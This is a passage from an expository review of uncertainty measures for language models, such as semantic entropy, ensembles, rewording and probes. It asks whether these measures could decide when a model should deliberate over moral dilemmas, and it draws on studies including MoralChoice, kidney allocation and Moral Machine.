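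More promisingly, P(IK) rises when the prompt includes a relevant article. If moral confidence behaved the same way, it would rise when the prompt mentioned that the mother had asked not to know her diagnosis. Low confidence could then be a sign that the prompt lacks a fact the user might supply. However, wrong hints partly fooled the model, so a user's one-sided account might also mislead it.

Correcting any of these signals with a temperature, a probe or a Brier reward requires labels. Clear cases can provide them, since nearly everyone agrees on the answers. An engineer could fit the correction on clear cases and apply it to contested ones, but the trivia-trained P(IK) did badly when it was similarly applied to unfamiliar material.

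## Semantic entropy and disagreement between answers or models

Disagreement between repeated answers from one model, or between several models, is a confidence signal that doesn't require labeled data. The hope is that a model's answers will vary more when they are less reliable.

Measuring disagreement requires a rule for when two answers count as different. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, use the capital of France as an example. Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The usual measure of spread is *entropy*, H = −Σ p log₂ p, which is zero when one answer has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. Over the three wordings it is 1.36 bits. But two of the wordings mean the same thing, and adding their probabilities together leaves 0.9 for Paris and 0.1 for London, which gives 0.47 bits. This second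 figure is the semantic entropy. (The paper uses natural logarithms, so its figures are 0.94 and 0.33.)

### How the method works

The best-known version comes from Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. For each question, they sampled ten answers from a model at temperature 1, which leaves its probabilities unchanged. They also sampled one answer at temperature 0.1, which nearly always picks the most probable tokens, and graded it as the model's answer.

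GPT-3.5 then helped sort the ten answers into groups. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, so "Paris" matches "The capital of France is Paris". The program compared each new answer with one member of every existing group, and the answer either joined a group or started a new one. The researchers then added up the probabilities within each group and computed the entropy over the groups. If token probabilities are unavailable, each group's share of the ten answers can be used instead, which worked about as well in the tests.

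### Which errors it catches

Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to detect *confabulations*, which they define as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, a model asked which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets might name the right variant on one run and a neighbouring variant on the next, even though only the random seed changed.

They tested six open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on five sets of questions: trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real Google searches and elementary mathematics. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True), 0.691 for ordinary entropy (which treats every wording as a separate answer) and 0.687 for a classifier they trained on labelled answers. Semantic entropy worked almost equally well across model families and sizes, while P(True) improved in larger models and might catch up in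 very capable ones.

In earlier experiments by Kuhn and colleagues, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 on trivia and 0.77 on questions about a passage. Just counting the distinct meanings among ten answers did nearly as well on trivia (0.79) but not on the passage questions (0.66). The model's answers had an average of 3.89 distinct meanings on the trivia questions it got wrong and 1.89 on those it got right.

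All these models are now old, and an AUROC of 0.79 still leaves about one pair in five in the wrong order.

### A moral dilemma sampled ten times

Yuan, Murukannaiah and Singh (2024), in *Right vs. Right*, have a dilemma about a woman who discovers that her brother is cheating on his wife. She can urge him to confess or keep his secret. Suppose a model answers ten times, giving a verdict and a reason each time (the replies are invented):

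| Verdict | Reason | Replies |
|---|---|---|
| Urge him to confess | His wife deserves the truth | 4 |
| Urge him to confess | The harm grows the longer he hides it | 3 |
| Urge him to confess | He should have the chance to tell her himself | 2 |
| Keep the secret | Her first loyalty is to her brother | 1 |

The replies divide 9 to 1 when grouped by verdict. The entropy is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.47 bits, the same as for Paris and London. They divide 4, 3, 2 and 1 when grouped by reason, and the entropy is 1.85 bits, close to the maximum of 2 for four groups. A gate that triggers deliberation above 1 bit would accept the fast answer if the replies were grouped by verdict, but not if they were grouped by reason.

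Mutual entailment would produce the second grouping, because "confess, since she deserves the truth" doesn't imply "confess, since the harm grows". If the prompt asked for only the verdict, the same test would produce the first. Farquhar and colleagues found a milder form of this problem when a model dated a television service's launch to "1 October 1998" in some answers and "1998" in others. The full date implies the year but the year doesn't imply the full date, so the method detected uncertainty where there was almost none.

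Setting a separate threshold for each rule doesn't solve the problem, because the rule also changes which cases rank as more uncertain. Suppose a second dilemma gets six replies for one verdict and four for the other, and all the replies on each side give the same reason. Its entropy is 0.97 bits under either rule, which makes it less certain than the first dilemma when replies are grouped by verdict but more certain when they are grouped by reason.

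Grouping replies by verdict seems better if the gate is meant to correct verdicts. Nine replies that reach the same verdict for three different reasons may even show that the verdict is well supported. Grouping by reason might be preferable if the gate is also meant to improve the explanation.

With only two possible verdicts, however, semantic entropy depends only on the size of the majority, so it ranks cases in the same order as a count of votes. When the verdict comes first and is a single word, that count is a rough estimate of the token probability, which the model already produces. Farquhar and colleagues also sampled only from the most probable tokens, keeping just enough to cover 90% of the probability. With that setting, a one-word verdict with a probability above 0.9 would appear in all ten samples every time, and one with a probability of 0.85 would do so about one time in five.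 For two-way moral verdicts, then, sampling adds computation and noise. It is more useful for open questions, such as what the woman should say to her brother.

Replies to open questions are longer, though, and two paragraphs of advice will rarely imply each other in full. To handle this in biographies written by GPT-4, Farquhar and colleagues split each biography into separate claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled new answers to those questions. This worked better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true, but the test had only 150 claims, 45 of them false. Moral advice would probably be harder to split up because it mixes facts with judgments.

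### What the extra samples cost

Whether sampling is worthwhile depends on how much computation deliberation takes compared with a fast answer. If a fast answer takes one unit, deliberation takes D units, and the gate sends a fifth of cases to deliberation, then a gate based on token probabilities uses an average of 1 + 0.2D units per case, and one based on ten extra samples uses 11 + 0.2D. Deliberating on every case uses D units, so the first gate saves computation when D is above 1.25, but the second only when D is above 13.75. A long chain of reasoning can easily take more computation than fourteen one-word verdicts, but it may not take more than fourteen full paragraphs. Sorting the answers by meaning adds little computation, according to Kuhn and colleagues, whose sorting model was far smaller than the one that wrote the answers.

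Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, tried to estimate semantic entropy without sampling several answers to each new question. They computed semantic entropy in the usual way for a set of training questions, labelled each question "high" or "low", and trained a probe to predict that label from the model's internal activity. The trained probe needs only one run of the model. Like P(IK), it can be used before the model answers. Its predictions from the activity at the last token of the question were only slightly worse than those from the end of the answer.

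When the researchers added a passage containing the answer to each trivia question, a small Llama model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimates also fell, although it had not been trained with such passages.

The probe detected wrong answers about as well as one trained directly on right and wrong labels when the questions came from collections used in training. On unfamiliar collections it did better, by 2 to 10 points of AUROC (on a scale of 100) depending on the model. It still did worse than full sampling. Another advantage for moral questions is that nobody has to decide which verdicts are right in order to train it, though Kossen and colleagues tested it only on factual questions.

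### Questions with more than one good answer

Answers can also vary because several of them are good. For *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) wrote 539 questions in three versions each to separate this case from ignorance. The first version had a single right answer. The second accepted any of several, as in "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." The third left out a key detail, so the only good response was to ask what the user meant.

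One study tested 16 uncertainty signals on five models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B. It scored each signal by how much accuracy improves when the least certain answers are dropped. A score of 0 is no better than dropping answers at random, and a score of 1 means dropping them in the best possible order.

| Signal | One right answer | Several valid answers | Clear and vague questions mixed |
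|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 |
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 |
| Verbalized confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 |

Every signal performed worse outside the first column. Semantic entropy worsened less than verbalized confidence when several answers were valid. But it outperformed the plain probability of the answer, which takes no extra samples, by only about 0.01 throughout, so the large advantage that Farquhar and colleagues reported may not appear with newer models and other questions.

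Goloburda and colleagues found that a model looks unsure when a question has several valid answers, even though any of them would do, and that it can look sure of an answer it has no basis for when the question is vague. Moral cases can have either problem. A contested dilemma may have two defensible verdicts, and another dilemma may lack a decisive fact, such as whether the wife already knows about the affair. If the model assumes the same thing about that fact every time, its ten answers will agree and the gate will let the verdict stand.

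### Disagreement between models

Ten answers from one model can't show whether another model would have answered differently. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) proposed training several networks, five by default, on the same data and averaging their predicted probabilities. Each network started from different random values and was trained on the data in a different order. The averaged predictions were less confident on inputs unlike the training data.

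A *deep ensemble* of this kind lets one divide the uncertainty about a single case into two parts. Let p₁ to p₅ be the models' probabilities and p̄ their average. Then

H(p̄) = average of H(p₁), …, H(p₅) + disagreement.

The left side is the total uncertainty. The first term on the right is the average uncertainty within the models, and the remainder is the uncertainty from differences between them. Here are three invented results for the brother's secret, showing the probability that each of five models gives to "urge him to confess".

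| Probabilities from the five models | Average | Total (bits) | Within models | Between models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.60, 0.60, 0.60, 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0 |
| 0.98, 0.98, 0.98, 0.03, 0.03 | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| 0.98, 0.98, 0.98, 0.98, 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0 |

The first two rows have the same average and the same total, but every model in the first row is uncertain, while the models in the second give contradictory answers with near certainty. A gate that used only the average would treat the two rows alike. The first row might justify telling the user that the question is close. The second is a better reason to deliberate or ask a person, because the verdict depends on which model the user happened to ask.

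Researchers often call the within-model part *aleatoric* uncertainty, meaning that it lies in the data, and the between-model part *epistemic*, meaning that it comes from missing information. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) classifies semantic entropy as aleatoric, which makes sense because all its samples come from one model. Farquhar and colleagues don't separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

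Training five large language models just to compare them would usually cost too much, which is why Kuhn and colleagues used only one. The practical substitute is to query models from different companies. But these models differ in their data and post-training as well as their random initial weights, so they may disagree because their developers trained them toward different values. More data wouldn't remove that disagreement, so "epistemic" describes it less well.

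### Rewording the question

An engineer can also use the same model and reword the question, which Farquhar and colleagues suggest as an extension of their method. If the verdict changes when only the wording does, it depended on something other than the moral facts.

Yuan and colleagues put 1,730 dilemmas to 20 models in four forms. They asked each model to choose between two actions and, separately, whether the first action was better than the second. They also asked both questions with the actions in reverse order. They set the temperature to 0, so repeating an identical question should have produced almost no disagreement.

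| Model | Same choice in either order | Same choice in all four forms |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96.1% | 82.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 91.7% | 77.7% |
| Qwen2 72B | 96.3% | 75.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 94.8% | 68.7% |

The second column is bound to be somewhat lower, because a model has more chances to change its choice across four forms than across two. Even so, GPT-3.5 changed its choice at least once in nearly a third of the dilemmas. Newer and larger models were generally more consistent, and developers have since replaced all of these models, so current figures may be better.

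Jotautaitė, Phuong and colleagues (2025), in *From Stability to Inconsistency*, varied the number of options instead. Each of their 1,079 dilemmas had six possible actions, one for each of these values: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. The models chose from all six actions, from three or from two, or said whether they would take a single action. GPT-4o rarely chose the sanctity action from a list but agreed to it fairly often when it was the only one offered. Those answers can be consistent, since an action can be acceptable without being the best of six. Llama 3 70B's answers are harder to reconcile, because it often chose the authority action from the full list but rejected it when it was offered alone.

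Rewording can expose instability that repeated sampling misses, and trying a handful of wordings takes less compute than drawing ten samples. But some changes of verdict may come from the form of the question, for example if a model tends to answer "yes" to any comparison. A gate would then escalate cases for reasons unrelated to their difficulty. Neither study tested whether the dilemmas with unstable verdicts were the ones people disagree about, or the ones where deliberation would have helped.

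### Errors without disagreement

The last row of the ensemble table shows five models that all give 0.98 to the same verdict. If that verdict is wrong, no measure of disagreement will reveal it. The same is true when a single model makes the same mistake ten times out of ten. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't address errors a model has learned from its training data or from a badly chosen training objective.

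How much this matters depends on how often models fail together. If five models are each wrong in 10% of cases and their errors are independent, all five will be wrong in one case in 100,000. If they are always wrong on the same cases, all five will be wrong in one case in ten.

Language models' errors are far from independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the exam answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models on the first leaderboard both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On the second, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more errors in common, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with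 no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer to more than 99% of the questions they both missed. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

Total agreement on a wrong answer is much rarer. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), there were 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models got wrong. All 37 chose the same wrong option out of ten on one of these questions, and 36 did on six others.

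Shared errors can also cause problems after a gate escalates a question to another model. Kim and colleagues found that a model grading another's work accepts wrong answers that match its own, and so overrates models less accurate than itself. A larger model reviewing a fast answer could approve a mistake for the same reason.

With moral verdicts, agreement between mistaken models is harder to interpret. If the only options are "wrong" and "acceptable", two models that are both mistaken about a case always give the same answer. We would need to know whether they tend to be mistaken about the same cases, and no one has an answer key for contested cases. But there is evidence that models lean the same way. Jotautaitė and colleagues found very similar preferences in the GPT, Claude, Llama and Gemini families. When choosing among all six actions, every model favoured care and fairness and seldom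 picked loyalty or sanctity. Yuan and colleagues found that models preferred truth to loyalty an average of 93% of the time in dilemmas where they kept to one choice in all four forms.

Models with similar averages may still disagree on individual cases, and a shared preference isn't necessarily an error. Language models wrote the dilemmas in both studies and may have made the loyalty and sanctity options less convincing. Still, Jotautaitė and colleagues note that the models' shared profile roughly matches the morality of rich Western countries. An ensemble of such models might agree that the woman should urge her brother to confess, and a gate triggered by disagreement would let that verdict stand, although many people elsewhere would put family loyalty first.

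Defenders of disagreement signals can reply that unstable errors are common enough to be worth catching, and the results from Farquhar and colleagues support this. The trained classifier in their tests could in principle detect consistent errors as well as unstable ones, yet semantic entropy outperformed it, which suggests that a large share of the errors were unstable. It is uncertain whether this is still true of stronger models, because the errors of more accurate models overlap more.

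Disagreement between models can also flag questions that a majority vote gets wrong. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions, and those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model, at 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, so about nine in ten of the vote's errors (14.1 of 15.7 percentage points) were on questions that some model answered correctly. A gate that escalated every disagreement would have caught those errors. It would also have escalated every question on which a single weak model disagreed with a correct majority, and with 15 models that could be a large share of the total.

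## MoralChoice and kidney allocation: are models unsure where people are?

Uncertainty would be a useful trigger for deliberate moral reasoning if models gave firm answers to clear cases and were unsure about contested ones. In the first large test of this, *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) put 1,367 moral scenarios to 28 language models, and most of them behaved in roughly that way. The exceptions included the most capable models of the time, and models released since mostly resemble the exceptions.

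### The scenarios

Each scenario in the MoralChoice survey describes a situation in a sentence or two and offers two actions, at least one of which breaks a rule. The rules, such as "do not kill" and "do not cheat", come from a list of ten by the philosopher Bernard Gert.

In the 687 *low-ambiguity* scenarios, one action is plainly better. For example, a driver can slow down for a pedestrian or accelerate and hit him. GPT-4 wrote 1,142 drafts. The researchers removed duplicates and incoherent drafts, then kept the scenarios that at least two of three annotators judged to have a clearly preferable action.

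In the 680 *high-ambiguity* scenarios, there are moral reasons against both actions. In one, a terminally ill mother in constant pain asks her child to help her die. The researchers wrote 100 of these scenarios by hand, ten for each rule, and used an older OpenAI model to generate more in the same style. They cut about 2,000 drafts down to 680. Annotators recorded which rules each action broke, but the researchers used their own judgment, not a vote, to decide that people would find these cases hard.

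### Measuring a model's choice

The 28 models came from seven companies and ranged from one with 80 million parameters to GPT-4. Scherrer and colleagues could not get token probabilities for several of them, so they estimated each model's preference by sampling its answers.

The MoralChoice researchers used three question templates, in which the model had to answer with a letter (A or B), repeat the action it preferred, or answer yes or no to a comparison. They used each template with the two actions in both orders, which made six question forms. They sampled five replies per form for each low-ambiguity scenario and ten for each high-ambiguity one, and a program matched each reply to an action.

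The *action likelihood* is the total probability of all replies s that express a preference for action a in scenario x:

p(a | x) = Σ p(s | x).

In practice, it is the share of sampled replies that choose a. The *action entropy*, H = −Σ p(a | x) log₂ p(a | x), is semantic entropy with replies grouped by verdict, so with two actions it runs from 0 to 1 bit. Averaging the action likelihood over the six forms gives the *marginal action likelihood*, p̄. The last measure, *question-form consistency*, compares the probabilities p_z from each form z with that average:

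consistency = 1 − (1/6) Σ KL(p_z ‖ p̄).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p_z log₂(p_z / p̄), which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. As with a deep ensemble, the entropy of the average distribution is the sum of a part within the forms and a part between them, and the second part equals 1 minus the consistency.

Here are two invented models' answers to the mother's request. The first column shows the share of replies that refuse to help, with one figure for each question form.

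| Share refusing, by form | Average | Entropy of the average | Within forms | Between forms | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 0.8, 0 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.12 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The first model leans towards refusing however the question is put. The second is nearly always certain, but one wording reverses its answer.

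If a model gave no valid reply to a question form, the researchers set its likelihood for that form to 0.5. Some of the apparent uncertainty therefore comes from refusals and from models that failed to follow the instructions.

### What the 2023 models chose

On the low-ambiguity scenarios, most models strongly favoured the commonsense action. Six of the smallest were much less certain, for two reasons. OpenAI's three small models gave each answer with high confidence, but the answer changed with the question template or the order of the options. The other three, from Google and the research project BigScience, answered consistently but with low confidence in every version of the question.

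In some of the clear cases, at least seven of the 28 models gave the disfavoured action a marginal likelihood of 75% or more. These actions included faking a foul in basketball, dealing oneself better cards from the bottom of the deck, and taking a shortcut in a marathon when nobody was likely to notice. Many of these scenarios involved sports or games. The faked foul is debatable, since some players regard it as part of the game, but the marathon shortcut hardly is. Deliberation might correct such errors, but a gate that escalates only uncertain answers would not trigger it for these confident ones.

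On the high-ambiguity scenarios, most models split their answers almost evenly between the two actions. The seven exceptions were OpenAI's GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and text-davinci-003, Anthropic's Claude v1.3 and Claude Instant v1.1, and Google's PaLM 2 and Flan-T5-XL. Their marginal entropy averaged 0.7 bits, equivalent to a split of about 80 to 20. Since that is an average, their answers were more evenly split on some dilemmas and almost all the same on others.

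Four of them, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and the two Claude models, also agreed with each other. Across the high-ambiguity scenarios, every pair of the four had preferences that correlated at 0.75 or higher, while none of the four correlated above 0.28 with any model in a second group of mostly open models. All four preferred to refuse the mother's request, to continue a revolution against an oppressive regime even though people would die, and to tell a colleague that a friend had taken credit for their work.

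Scherrer and colleagues suspected that training on human preferences had given these models firm views that carried over to ambiguous cases. GPT-4's loss of calibration in post-training is consistent with this. But the models differed in many other ways, so comparing them can't isolate the cause, and all 28 are now obsolete.

### Newer models are more decided

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tested 22 models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 302 of the high-ambiguity dilemmas. They used the same method, with 60 replies per dilemma, and switched reasoning off, so the answers were fast. Most models now took a firm side on each dilemma, usually the side that kept the rule. For 19 of the 22, the median probability of the rule-breaking action was below 0.5, and newer models from most companies leaned further towards the rule than older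 ones.

An average probability can hide this kind of firmness. A model that gives 50% to every dilemma and a model that gives 0% to half of them and 100% to the rest have the same average. Sauter and Schirmer therefore report *boundary mass*, the share of dilemmas on which a model is close to an even split:

BM(δ) = share of dilemmas with |p − 0.5| ≤ δ.

With δ = 0.1, boundary mass is the share of dilemmas on which the model gives the rule-breaking action a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. On a subset of 108 dilemmas, it averaged 0.14 for open models and 0.06 for closed ones such as GPT and Claude. A gate that escalated only dilemmas in that band would therefore escalate about one in seven for open models and one in 17 for closed ones, although the researchers who wrote the dilemmas meant all of them to be hard.

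In a survey, 132 volunteers each answered one version of each of 20 dilemmas by gut feeling. Their pooled answers were more divided than those of the GPT and Claude 4.5 models. With the wider band of δ = 0.2, the volunteers' boundary mass was 0.60, meaning that neither side had more than 70% support on 12 of the 20 dilemmas. The models' boundary mass was at most 0.2.

The other comparison with people uses *cross-entropy*, the same kind of penalty used in pretraining. If a share h of people choose an action and the model gives it probability q, the standard formula is −[h ln q + (1 − h) ln(1 − q)]. Some invented values show what this penalizes.

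| Share of people choosing the action | Model's probability | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| 0.55 | 0.99 | 2.08 |
| 0.55 | 0.01 | 2.54 |
| 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.24 |
| 0.95 | 0.01 | 4.38 |

The score for the clear case in the last two rows depends almost entirely on which side the model takes. On the nearly even split, a firm answer scores badly on either side, so high cross-entropy on contested dilemmas is mostly a sign that a model is more decided than people are.

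The study also uses a cruder measure, agreement. It sorts each dilemma into one of three bands (rule-breaking action preferred, ambiguous, or rule-keeping action preferred) and counts how often the model and people fall into the same band.

| Model | Agreement with people | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.30 | 0.743 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.45 | 0.762 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.50 | 1.664 |
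| GPT-4o mini | 0.65 | 2.801 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.45 | 3.435 |

GPT-5.1 agreed with people exactly as often as Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, but its cross-entropy was more than four times as high. Sauter and Schirmer describe the newer GPT and Claude models as overconfident because their preferences stay firm even where they differ from people's.

Llama 2 had the best cross-entropy of all 22 models but tied for the lowest agreement. The researchers attributed its hesitation to noise. It also refused or gave invalid replies far more often than the others, and a form with no valid reply again counted as 0.5. A program that always answered 50% would score 0.69 (assuming natural logarithms, which the values suggest) and beat every model in the study, so a low score doesn't prove moral insight.

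The human figures are also rough. Each dilemma had four versions, and only about 33 people saw each version, so a share near 50% could easily be off by 15 points or more. The sample was young, and 86% had a European cultural background.

### A firm answer can depend on a missing detail

The study mainly tested how responses change when a dilemma gains a morally relevant detail. In one dilemma, a gang has kidnapped some hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill its leader. One version mentions the deaths and crimes the killing could prevent, another describes the hostages' terrified screams, and a third makes the hostages "your family". Such details usually raised models' probability of choosing the rule-breaking action by 5 to 15 percentage points. People shifted in the same direction, by 8 points for consequences, 11 for suffering and 12 for closeness, whereas most models responded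 most to consequences.

As expected, models with low boundary mass generally reversed their verdicts less often. But GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, which were very decisive on the original dilemmas, often changed their verdicts when the prompt stressed consequences or suffering. In a dilemma about banning a controversial user from a social media platform, some models reversed completely once the prompt spelled out the harm, while people shifted only moderately.

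A complete reversal isn't necessarily a fault, because the new detail may deserve that much weight. But it matters for a gate, because 60 identical replies across six question forms can still depend on a fact the user left out. Detecting that dependence would require varying the facts themselves.

### Offering models a coin to flip

MoralChoice makes models pick a side, which could make them look more decided than they would if they had another option. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) gave them one. Each question describes two patients who need the same donor kidney, and the model decides who gets it. The patients differ in age, how much they drank before their diagnosis, or how many family members depend on them. The human answers came from earlier studies that used the same questions.

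The first experiment offered no option to avoid choosing between the two patients. Nine models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, each went through the same 14 pairs of patients 60 times. People chose the less popular patient in 17.3% of their answers. The eight models with published figures departed from their own usual choice in between 0.2% (Llama 3.3 70B) and 6.2% (Claude 3.5 Haiku) of answers.

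The researchers then added the option of flipping a coin. People chose it at a fairly even rate across the scenarios. The models rarely chose it, and even Claude 3.5 Haiku, which chose it most often, did so far less than people did. Replacing the coin with "both patients deserve the kidney", "neither patient deserves the kidney", "both patients are too similar" or "I need more information" made little difference overall, although the wording affected Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

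These conversations kept the model's earlier answers in context. When each question was asked on its own, three models chose the coin flip slightly more often. Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3 each chose it every time for one pair of patients who differed only in their drinking, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did so for two such pairs. Because the answers to those questions never varied, their entropy would have been zero. A gate based only on variation between samples would therefore have missed the one kind of doubt the models expressed.

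In another set of questions, when one patient was better on every attribute, people typically agreed more than 90% of the time, and the models agreed with them. But when the attributes conflicted, most models often favoured the patient most people had not chosen. For example, these models gave more weight to the years of life a transplant would add, while people cared more about time spent on the waiting list. Dickerson and colleagues conclude that noise can't explain these differences, because the models' priorities were stable.

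Other choices were less stable. When the researchers swapped the order of the two patients in the 14 original pairs, Claude 3.5 Haiku's preference changed in five pairs, GPT-4o's in one, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's in none. All the changes came in pairs where the patients had different numbers of dependents, so those two models seemed to have no fixed weighting for dependents.

### Training models to hesitate

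Dickerson and colleagues tested whether training could teach four open models, of 4 to 27 billion parameters, when to be undecided. They used data from 132 people who had each made 40 allocation decisions, with a coin flip as an option. They trained the models on 30 decisions per person (3,960 in all) and tested them on the remaining ten.

After training, the models imitated people's choices better. Qwen3-14B's accuracy rose from 45% to 66%, about the same as the 64% reached by a decision tree, a very simple predictor, trained on the same data. The models also started to flip coins, which none of them had done before.

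However, the models often flipped the coin on different questions than people did. More than 60% of their flips fell on questions where the person had picked a patient, and they did not flip in more than 75% of the cases where the person had. If a gate used these flips to predict human indecision, most of its escalations would be wrong, and it would miss most cases of indecision.

Some of those misses were unavoidable because the prompt described the two patients but not the person whose answer the model had to predict, and one person may hesitate where another doesn't. Still, the experiment shows that a model can learn to be indecisive about as often as people are without learning which cases make them indecisive. A developer who checked only the overall rate would think the training had worked.

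### Is a decided answer to a contested case an error?

Dickerson and colleagues argue that a system used for moral decisions should show uncertainty where people do. If a hospital consulted one model about every kidney allocation and the model always resolved the same conflict the same way, its answers would hide disagreement among reasonable people. Users might also conclude from its firm answers that the question is settled.

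One objection is that a divided population may consist of people who are each quite sure. Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, asked 2,159 people for verdicts on dilemmas from an online forum, oversampling highly divisive ones. In 55% of the 4,318 judgments, participants started at the highest confidence level available. Sampling one model 60 times is more like asking one such person 60 times than polling 60 people, so by that standard a model that always gives the same verdict is behaving normally.

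Dickerson and colleagues reply that a deployed model answers many users, so society receives the spread of its answers. This is a good argument about influence, but it doesn't show that any particular verdict is mistaken.

Some firm verdicts may also reflect a coherent view. According to Sauter and Schirmer, annotators agreed that exactly one action broke the relevant rule in 544 of the 680 high-ambiguity scenarios. Anyone who thinks such rules should nearly always win would therefore have a clear answer in four out of five scenarios. A model that refuses to kill the gang's leader however the question is worded may be applying a principle that many thoughtful people hold, and the principle isn't wrong just because other thoughtful people reject it.

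The kidney results make it hard to extend this defence to every firm verdict, because a coherent view about dependents shouldn't change with the order in which the patients appear. The coin flips also address the objection about individuals, because each flip was one person's choice. They show that some people hesitate over these cases, which the models hardly ever did.

Chen and colleagues showed some participants how the forum's users had voted. Afterwards, 15.9% of judgments weakened, meaning that the person changed the verdict or became less confident, compared with 5.3% in a control group. Learning that others disagreed therefore swayed some people, but most stayed at least as sure as before.

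A split among people is only weak evidence that a model's firm verdict is wrong, and the firmness doesn't do much to show that the model has weighed the matter. A better test would ask the model which action it chooses and what share of people would choose the same, because the entropy of its verdicts can't show whether it recognizes the dispute. Suppose it gives 99% to its own verdict on a dilemma that divides people 55 to 45. If it also predicts a split near 55 to 45, it has a settled view and an accurate picture of the dispute. If it predicts 95% agreement, it doesn't know how divided people are.

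### Would deliberation settle it?

A gate based on entropy would have sent a large share of the contested cases to deliberation for most of the 2023 models, but it would let most of the recent models' fast answers stand.

The extra deliberation might not have achieved much. Sauter and Schirmer repeated their tests on GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-8B with reasoning switched on. For GPT-5.1, the average probability of the rule-breaking action never changed by more than 2.5 percentage points. For Qwen3-8B, it changed by 5.4 points on dilemmas with added consequences and by 1 point or less on the others.

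These averages could hide changes in individual verdicts, since a switch towards the rule on one dilemma cancels a switch away from it on another. The two models also reasoned about every dilemma, even those on which they were already firm, so the result doesn't show what would happen if a gate selected only the uncertain ones for reasoning. But it gives no sign that reasoning changes these models' general view of contested cases.

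Where people are divided, the model might help more by setting out both sides, or by leaving the decision to the person who has to live with it, than by giving a second verdict. Deliberation is more useful in clear cases such as the marathon shortcut. Sauter and Schirmer tested only the high-ambiguity dilemmas, so it is still unknown whether newer models make confident mistakes on the clear ones.

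## Moral Machine and social-pressure tests: what moral confidence reflects

The MoralChoice and kidney experiments measured how firm models' verdicts are, but not why they are firm. A model might give an option a probability of 0.95 because of the moral facts of the case, because the option is labelled "1", or because a remark elsewhere in the prompt favours it, and a confidence gate would treat all three cases the same way.

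### One threshold for 32 models

Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues (2025), in *Dropouts in Confidence*, measured the confidence of 32 open models with between half a billion and 70 billion parameters. Their scenarios follow the Moral Machine experiment, a 2018 survey about whom a self-driving car should spare when its brakes fail. They varied nine moral dimensions one at a time, with 1,000 random scenarios for each. Six concern those at risk: how many there are, their age, fitness, gender and social status, and whether they are people or pets. The other three are whether the pedestrians obeyed the traffic light, whether the car protects its passengers or the pedestrians, and whether it swerves.

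The models had to choose between "Case 1" and "Case 2". The researchers supplied the word "Case" so that the next token would be the number. The tokens "1" and "2" already had about 98% of the probability between them, and the researchers rescaled the two probabilities to add up to 1. The paper's confidence score is (2p − 1)², where p is the probability of the preferred option. The score is 0 for an even split, 0.25 at p = 0.75 and 0.81 at p = 0.95.

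This score varied more between models than between moral dimensions. Most of Google's Gemma models were very confident whatever the scenario was about, while most of Meta's Llama models were much less confident. Only a few models, such as the tiny Qwen3-0.6B, varied a lot from one dimension to another.

With a single threshold, whether a case is escalated would therefore depend mainly on which model is answering. Suppose one model usually gives its preferred option a confidence of 0.97 and another usually gives 0.70. A threshold of 0.80 would accept nearly all of the first model's answers and escalate nearly all of the second's, even on the same dilemmas. An engineer who switched a product from one model family to another would have to set the threshold again.

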